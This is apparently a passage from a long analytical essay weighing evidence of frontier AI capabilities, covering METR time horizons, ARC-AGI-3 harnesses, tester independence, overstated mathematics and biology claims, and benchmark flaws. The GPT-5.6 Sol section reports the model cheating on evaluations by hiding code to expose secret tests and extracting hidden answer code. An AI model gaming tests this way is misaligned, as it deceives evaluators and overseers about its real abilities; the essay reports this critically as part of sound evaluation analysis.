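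Open-weight models are further behind closed models on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the top open-weight model on cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On a test of reasoning about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind. The gap may also be wider on private tests than on well-known public ones.

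Someone who distrusts everything closed developers say therefore still has good reason to accept that models about as capable as the frontier of four to seven months ago exist and work without human help. A closed developer could in principle fake the last few months of progress, but it would have to do so again with every release as open-weight models kept reaching the level it had faked.

Leading open-weight models are too large to run on an ordinary laptop, and testers often rent them from a hosting company instead of running them in their own office. The argument depends on anyone with the equipment being able to repeat the test. Running a model offline also doesn't show that it can reason. It may have memorised the answers during training, so the problems have to be new.

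### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be before a model becomes more likely to fail than to succeed. It introduced this measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A task's length is the time a skilled human takes to do it, regardless of how long the model takes.

METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a clear definition of success so that a computer can score it. It then pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which a single very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses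 experts' estimates or the time someone took during quality checks.

Next, METR puts the model in a harness, which is software that gives the model tools and manages its attempts. METR adjusts the harness using a small set of practice tasks, then has the model attempt each task in the main set six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and METR rescores those.

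Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the 50 percent time horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. If *h* is one hour and *b* is 1, the model should succeed on 80 percent of attempts at 15-minute tasks, 50 percent at one-hour tasks and 20 percent at four-hour tasks.

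A model with a two-hour horizon may still fail at some tasks that a person can do in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human testers know as little about each task as a new hire would, and an experienced employee might need much less time. METR also found that models do worse on messier work and when people judge the result as a whole. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

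### From one hour to at least sixteen

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates for 14 models, based on a larger set of tasks. The first three figures below come from that release, and the last two from later additions to METR's chart.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
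| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The horizon doubled at least four times in about 13 months. In its original paper, METR reported a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and suspected that the pace had increased in 2024.

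The individual figures are less certain than they look in the table. On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent cut would lower Claude Opus 4.5's figure from 5 hours 20 minutes to about 4 hours 16 minutes. The figures also depend on the choice of tasks. METR's earlier estimate for GPT-5, based on the smaller task set, was about 2 hours 17 minutes.

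METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is only a lower limit because the model was near the top of the range the test could measure. When METR added the model to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Few of those tasks take people that long, so a model's success or failure on a handful of them can change the estimate by many hours.

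Outsiders have checked METR's calculations. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so the early part of METR's trend looks more impressive than it was. The finding doesn't weaken the series from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onward in the same way, because that series starts at 60 minutes, and above 30 minutes the relationship between difficulty and human time is close to what METR assumed.

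METR treats the average human time for each task as exact, though it may come from only a few attempts and leaves out people who failed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for both problems and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves changed much more, rising by 28 to 47 percent when failed human attempts were counted. A consistent error in the human times could also make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

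An error of that last kind would affect every model in the same direction. If METR's horizons were all 2.3 times too long, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's would have been 26 minutes and Claude Mythos Preview's at least 7 hours, but the increase would still be at least sixteenfold. The growth rate could be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

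### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on the test's rules. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method to get a better score. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the secret tests would check. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

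The time horizon depends on how METR counts these runs.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving out the cheating gives such a wide range because it removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals at software and research tasks.

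METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and 270 hours if it counts as success, so skeptics and promoters can both cite METR. The lower figure is better for most purposes because people who hire a programmer want a working program, and cheating on a test doesn't show that a model can write one. It may still be too low, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. But even 5 hours, the bottom of the range under METR's standard rule, is five times the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet 16 months earlier. The scoring dispute makes GPT-5.6 Sol's exact ability very uncertain, but it doesn't make low ability plausible.

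### Longer tasks and questions of judgment

In November 2026, METR updated its time horizon tests to address the shortage of long tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update added more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

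Models did much worse when the work required judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff scored the designs and judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by having a computer check millions of answers, but a choice between research directions is harder to check this way. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, welcomed the new tasks and said the weak results didn't surprise him.

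These results are good reason to reject the claim that models can already do everything a researcher does. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar failure on Epoch's own office tasks, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) argues that METR's horizons greatly exceed what AI manages inside OpenAI and Google. The gains on tasks that a computer can score still stand. METR's finding that the models' best ideas were useless to it also makes METR more credible as a tester, because an organisation that existed to flatter developers would have little reason to publish it.

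### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

METR's tasks resemble work that developers train their models to do. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests general reasoning, tries to avoid this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to win. People can solve all of the games, which ARC Prize tried on about 500 members of the public who weren't selected for skill at puzzles. The score depends partly on how many actions a player needs, so a model can't do well by trying everything.

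ARC Prize keeps some of the games off the internet and uses these for its main scores, which makes it hard for a model to have memorised the answers. The games are not perfectly secret, because a closed model runs on its developer's computers and the developer could record what ARC Prize sends during a test.

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50 percent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the two harnesses differ. A long game produces more information than a model can handle at once, so the model needs a way to keep what it has learned. With the Standard harness, the model writes notes and chooses which to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own tools, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one turn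 to the next and compress long conversations.

OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July, when the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol got low scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it retain its reasoning and compress the conversation. OpenAI reported that result itself, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra later confirmed that such settings make a large difference. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent on the Provider Adapter harness, far above its best result on the Standard harness.

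ARC Prize still treats 62.7 percent as the figure to compare with other models' scores, because the Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. If each company used its own tools, a higher score might reflect a better model or better software for managing the model's memory. The Standard harness also provides all the information needed to win, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed with that.

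Many reports missed this distinction. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely spread comparison set Astra's 99.9 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW, a technology news site, admits that it published the comparison too. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026), published on launch day, gave both Astra scores in its opening paragraph and named the harness behind each. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, still an eightfold increase.

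The higher score, 99.9 percent, measures what Astra can do with the tools its developer built for it, and a customer who uses those tools may reasonably care more about that score. It came from ARC Prize's own test, so it is no more self-reported than the lower one. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. OpenAI's launch post quotes an ARC Prize official on this result, but the quotation doesn't mention that it depended on the adapter.

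ARC Prize's recordings also give some idea of how Astra solved the games. Its notes listed object positions, the rules it had worked out and its planned moves, in a compact shorthand it invented as it played. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze, then added rules for combat and moving guards. This looks much more like solving a problem than recalling an answer. But the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most real work, and ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

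### How independent the testers are

METR and ARC Prize design, run and score their own tests, but they can't test a closed model unless its developer gives them access. This matters little once a model is on sale, because testers can use it much as any customer would. Before release, the developer decides who can test the model and what they may publish, even when the tester is a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, which has tested Claude Mythos Preview.

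METR signed a confidentiality agreement to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. In return, METR could read the model's unedited reasoning and use a version without the usual safeguards. METR understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and says that none of its conclusions changed. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

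The arrangement caused a more serious problem in November 2026. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, saying it would help competitors. The result is better than a press release because people outside the company saw the data, but readers can't judge whether the data justify the conclusion. It therefore deserves much less weight than a score on a model they can use themselves.

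Funding from the company being tested can also compromise a test. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to produce FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and received most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a high score for its model o3, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the material, and Epoch withheld a set of problems from OpenAI.

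In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98 percent on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. No public evidence shows that the company broke its promise, but a skeptic can reasonably discount a score on problems whose solutions the developer may have held. A model that had learned the answers in training would do much worse on the problems Epoch withheld, so results on those deserve more weight than the overall score. Epoch also produces the index behind the four-month estimate for open-weight models. A problem with FrontierMath would affect that estimate less, because the index combines many tests and anyone can download the open-weight models and try them on new questions.

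## Overstated claims by frontier developers and the limits of test scores

A skeptic can make a stronger case by criticizing the large developers, as Bender, Zitron and Marcus do, than by criticizing the start-ups. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each made claims about their models that they later corrected or that outside experts disputed. Independent tests address only part of this case, because several of the claims were about unreleased models or one-off achievements that no outsider could repeat at the time.

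How much an overstated claim justifies skepticism about a model's capabilities depends on what remains true after the claim is corrected. Sometimes the model can't do the advertised task at all. In other cases it can, but less well than advertised, with more human help, or only after someone else has already done it.

### Google's video and Meta's leaderboard entry

Google announced its first Gemini models in December 2023 with a video in which a person draws a duck and plays rock, paper, scissors while Gemini comments aloud, apparently in real time. Google later confirmed that its staff had shown the model still frames and typed their prompts. Some prompts also gave Gemini more help than viewers could have guessed. For rock, paper, scissors, the staff showed it all three hand gestures and hinted that it was a game. Google did disclose under the video that it had shortened the delays and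 the answers, but it did not mention there that the prompts were typed rather than spoken.

Gemini had interpreted the pictures and answered the typed questions, but it had not followed live video and talked about it, which was the impressive part of the demo. Google and OpenAI have since released apps that do this, so the video exaggerated what Gemini could do in 2023 but fairly represented what came later.

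In April 2025, Meta advertised a second-place ranking for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. However, Meta had entered an experimental version that was tuned for conversation and that nobody could download. Meta mentioned this in its announcement, but many readers must have missed it. LMArena's operators said Meta should have been clearer, and they changed their rules. When they ranked the version Meta had released, it came 32nd.

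The votes measure which answers people like, and a chattier model can win votes without solving harder problems, so the fall from 2nd to 32nd is a poor measure of how much less capable the released model was. Still, anyone who used the ranking to compare Meta with its rivals got a badly wrong impression. The confusion didn't last long, partly because outsiders could run the released model themselves.

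### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, tracks on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, claimed on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved Erdős problems and had partial results on another eleven. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation". On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that OpenAI's researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

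The correction left no evidence of the claimed capability on those ten problems, only of a good literature search. Such searches are useful in a field where papers are scattered and terminology varies. The mathematician Terence Tao considered this sort of help the most immediate use of AI in mathematics.

Soon after the episode, in May 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A skeptic would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the episode that models couldn't solve open problems. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the disproof impressed Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture himself.

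OpenAI then exaggerated again, though by less. In August 2026 it announced ten results from Astra, the model it released the next month as GPT-6 Astra, on problems that had supposedly "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade." Experts soon found that two of the most exciting results relied on recent work. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, a proof about packing balls in spaces of very many dimensions depended on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator. Astra had presented the argument as its own. Another proof, in group theory, a branch of algebra, combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019.

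OpenAI changed its wording. Miller accused the company of research misconduct, while Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give credit and its publicity staff had not cared about accuracy. Neither claimed the proofs were wrong. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the group theory result "creative and at the same time elementary." The model's work was less original than OpenAI had suggested, but it still proved something the earlier papers had not.

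### The Navier–Stokes proof

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time.

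The institute's formulation contains four statements, and proving any one of them counts as a solution. Two assert that flows stay smooth, and two that they can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove both statements about breakdown. In its example, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that shrinks and speeds up until its speed becomes infinite. The official rules allow such a force, so OpenAI didn't misstate what it had solved. But the proof leaves open whether a flow can break down without an external force.

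OpenAI also supplied the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that every step follows from earlier ones. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that the mathematicians NPR interviewed believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from the dense 166-page paper.

The paper's argument is less well supported than its theorem. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the paper with the Lean code and finds that the two don't match. At one step, the paper claims to control *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The Lean code uses *m* + 5, so it proves a weaker statement by a somewhat different argument. A successful Lean check therefore doesn't establish that the paper's argument is right.

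The same article gives a school-level example. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is negative at *x* = 0. Asked to translate the proof into Lean, Astra used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The resulting Lean proof was valid even though the argument it was supposed to translate was wrong.

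The mismatch matters less for judging capability than for mathematicians who want to understand the argument, because a model that repairs a faulty proof while translating it has shown additional mathematical skill. Anders Hansen, one of the three researchers, thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

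It is harder to judge how much the model did by itself. By OpenAI's account, the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Staff moved agents from other problems to this one and passed useful ideas between groups. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that OpenAI's researchers estimated the cost in the millions of dollars. These conditions were extremely generous, and an ordinary customer shouldn't expect the same result from a single conversation.

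Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had also been studying the problem. They alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, saying that rumours of their work prompted its effort but that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before publication. It also says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the two men's use of its products helped improve its models. If so, Buckmaster and Alpöge would deserve some of the credit, although OpenAI points out that the two teams proved different results for simpler equations without viscosity.

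The prize rules won't settle the matter soon, because a solution has to appear in an approved academic outlet and then survive at least two years of scrutiny, as TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* explains. OpenAI also doesn't intend to claim the money.

On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a paper claiming a breakdown without any outside force, which would be a stronger result. Alpöge also announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Reports conflict on whether the Riemann proof has been verified. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* states that specialists have certified the Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that, for either proof, nobody outside the two teams had yet confirmed that the statement proved in Lean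 matches the original problem. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, was nonetheless 98 or 99 percent sure that the Riemann proof was correct.

Outsiders did make that check for another OpenAI claim. In October the company said it had solved the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematics behind particle physics, but it kept the proof secret. It convened five external physicists, who compared the statement in the Lean code with the official problem and said on November 10 that they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee published the code, but the 1,147-page written proof remained private. OpenAI chose the committee, but anyone can now repeat its comparison.

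### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, mostly from the same unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. A day later it withdrew three. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on that paper. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. In total, OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 manuscripts, about 2 percent, but a count made after one day is weak evidence of the final error rate because hardly anyone had read the papers.

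At the end of November, about 42 percent of the main results in the collection had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about the results without a Lean proof. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that the unverified ones could contain mistakes, so its announcement was more candid than the Erdős posts had been.

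The collection is also less impressive than its size suggests. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant and only one had a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to a figure from its repository reported in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each of the 372 groups answers about one problem, the model made publishable progress on around 9 percent of them. That would be a remarkable rate for open research questions, but someone who saw only the successes might think the model can answer almost anything. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too.

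OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper presenting its new math results came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it didn't release the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises people to treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. Anyone can check a finished proof, but that doesn't show how many attempts or how much human help the model needed.

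### Anthropic's enzyme discovery

Anthropic announced on September 23, 2026, that Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this the "Claude-led discovery" of a molecular machine that might edit genes. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes how 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a database for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Anthropic says such an analysis might take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

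The talk of gene editing was speculative. Anthropic's researchers haven't established what the sequences do, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, found the results very interesting but preliminary.

The discovery may not have been new either. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years and had shared unpublished findings with Claude while using it for their research. He was concerned that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on user transcripts and knows of no earlier publication describing the system (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says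 there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

Mestre's complaint partly supports Anthropic, because a second group's work on the same system makes it more likely that the pattern is real. But it also casts doubt on whether Claude worked out the pattern itself or learned about it from him. Anthropic could test this by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's group shared its findings. If the older model also noticed the pattern, it couldn't have learned it from the group's conversations.

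### When a benchmark misleads without a lie

A test score can be misleading even if everyone involved is honest. SWE-bench Verified, for years a leading test of programming ability, contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model receives the code and a problem description and writes a fix, which automated tests then check.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, the 27.6 percent of the set that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4 percent of these had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. For instance, a test may require a particular function name that the description never mentions, so a programmer who fixed the fault but chose another name would fail.

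That comes to about 82 flawed problems, or 16 percent of the 500 in the set. If their tests rejected every correct fix, a model that solved all 500 would score about 84 percent. Some correct fixes would pass by luck, so this isn't a strict ceiling. But a score well above it could mean the model had guessed or remembered what the tests required, rather than that it was better at programming.

The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. This can happen without intent to cheat, because the problems and their fixes are public and developers train models on huge amounts of public code. Flawed tests make a model look worse than it is and remembered answers make it look better, so readers can't tell from the published score which error is larger. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

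Replacing the benchmark doesn't solve the problem permanently. OpenAI recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro, and later in 2026 audited that too. Any test built from real software can have the same weaknesses, because its designers have to turn one programmer's solution into a rule for judging everyone else's. New problems also become familiar once people discuss them online. A skeptic can fairly disregard a gain of two or three points on such a test. A large gain that also appears on private or newly written problems is much harder to dismiss, as is METR's longer series of results.

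### From test scores to real work

Even when a model's test score is valid, the model may be less useful than one would expect from the score. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan summarized in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. At the upper end, programmers did more than twice as much coding per release as before.

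Some of the extra code may have been worthless. But programmers also have to decide what to build, review one another's work and test the result, and faster coding doesn't shorten those steps. The study is strong evidence against using the amount of code AI writes as a measure of productivity. It is weaker evidence that models can't program, since people would be unlikely to release 30 percent more software with a tool that didn't work.

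*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use language models, while the others had only the internet. The core tasks were completed by 5.2 percent of those with the models (about four people) and 6.6 percent of the others (about five). Models had been doing well on written biology tests, so the result is a good reason not to assume that a model with a high score will make a beginner competent in the lab.

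So few people succeeded that the trial can't distinguish no help from moderate help. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though chance could explain the differences. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those of late 2026. The trial shows that those models didn't help enough to get many novices through the whole series, but it can't show how much a newer model would help.

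In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on work closer to what the models' developers do. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

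Two cases are very few, and authors may be hard to please when someone else answers their question. Still, the result is consistent with METR's finding that models do much worse when a task needs judgment. A developer would be exaggerating to advertise an agent as an automated scientist if it can build and run an experiment but can't produce research that experts accept. Such an agent is still capable at engineering, so a skeptic would be wrong to call it fake.

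### What each correction takes away

Without the exaggeration, some of the developers' claims hold up much better than others. The estimates below concern the capability each company advertised, not how honestly it behaved.

| Claim | What is left | Effect on the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini talks about live video | Answers to typed questions about still images | Removed, for the model of 2023 |
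| Llama 4 ranks second | A released model that ranks 32nd | Reduced, by an uncertain amount |
| GPT-5 solved ten Erdős problems | A search that found existing solutions | Removed, for these problems |
| Astra made ten advances in mathematics | Proofs that partly rely on recent papers | Slightly reduced |
| A model solved Navier–Stokes | A Lean proof, at great expense and with some human direction | Slightly reduced |
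| A model produced hundreds of new results | Many formal proofs and many unchecked ones | Reduced, probably by less than half |
| Claude discovered an enzyme system | A promising pattern of unknown function | Undecided |

The estimate for the manuscripts assumes that the 42 percent of main results with a Lean proof are correct. If half of the others were wrong, 71 percent of the total would be correct. This may be too pessimistic, since Sutherland expects most to be correct or fixable. The assessment of the enzyme claim depends on whether Claude had learned of the pattern from Mestre's group. If it had, little of the claimed discovery would remain, though the agents would still have searched an enormous database. If it had not, Anthropic exaggerated the importance of the result more than the ability of the model.

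Like the start-up scandals, these cases aren't a random sample of what companies claim. But in two of the seven, the model had not done what the company announced, so a developer's unsupported word is not enough. The Navier–Stokes result is a poor candidate for a third such case, because anyone can run the Lean proof. OpenAI may still have received help it hasn't acknowledged, and its paper may contain errors.

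## Warnings of danger dismissed as marketing

Many critics treat developers' warnings that their models are dangerous as advertising, a way to tell investors that the models are powerful. Naureckas, who edits the media-criticism site FAIR, quotes Brian Phillips of The Ringer making this argument. Phillips thinks a company can't raise a trillion dollars by promising to make life a bit easier, but might do so by claiming to have "invented something so powerful that it has the potential to destroy humanity." Phillips adds that such talk makes people forgive poor products. When Google's AI search recommended putting glue on pizza, people who expected AI to transform civilization could excuse the mistake as a side effect of rapid progress.

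Other critics think the warnings are aimed at governments. In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, Ingram quotes David Sacks, a venture capitalist and White House adviser on AI, who accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He meant that the company frightens officials into writing rules that suit it and hurt start-ups.

This argument extends the scandal inference. If boasts and warnings are both marketing, nothing a developer says about its model's power counts as evidence.

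### From GPT-2 to "doom trolling"

Critics often trace the practice of using warnings of danger as marketing to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage coherently for a page or more. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was releasing only a much smaller version because people might use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. The press put this more strongly, as in TechRadar's *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release*. OpenAI's post didn't use the phrase "too dangerous to release", and it was frank about the model's weaknesses: GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and even on familiar topics it produced a reasonable sample only about half the time. OpenAI called its decision an experiment, admitted it might be wrong, and expected other researchers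 to be able to reproduce the model.

By August 2019, OpenAI had released progressively larger versions of GPT-2 and had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it. It also reported a Cornell study in which 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles, though a person had helped select the samples. According to MIT Technology Review, some researchers thought the replications had made it pointless to withhold the model, while others praised OpenAI for starting a discussion about publication. The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* reports that OpenAI released the full model that November, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse".

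The harm OpenAI feared had not appeared after nine months, but its description of the model's abilities was roughly accurate. Wilkins (2026), in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*, suggests that the warning helped OpenAI win a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, but gives no evidence for the connection. Microsoft may have invested because it liked the technology. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who were among those who signed the GPT-2 post, are now leaders of Anthropic. They may have taken a successful publicity method to a new company or had the same worry for seven years.

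In 2021, Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its technology's power and then warns about that power. The 2012 article that Karpf discussed, about whether ShotSpotter threatened privacy, may be an example. Vinsel was faulting critics for giving the product free advertising. Vice later used his term in a podcast about the industry's own talk of doom, remarking that people say a technology could ruin us all "when they're selling something."

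A critic who repeats a press release adds no evidence, because the critic knows only what the company has said. A company that issues a warning has at least tested its model, so the warning could be informative, but the company also has a product to sell.

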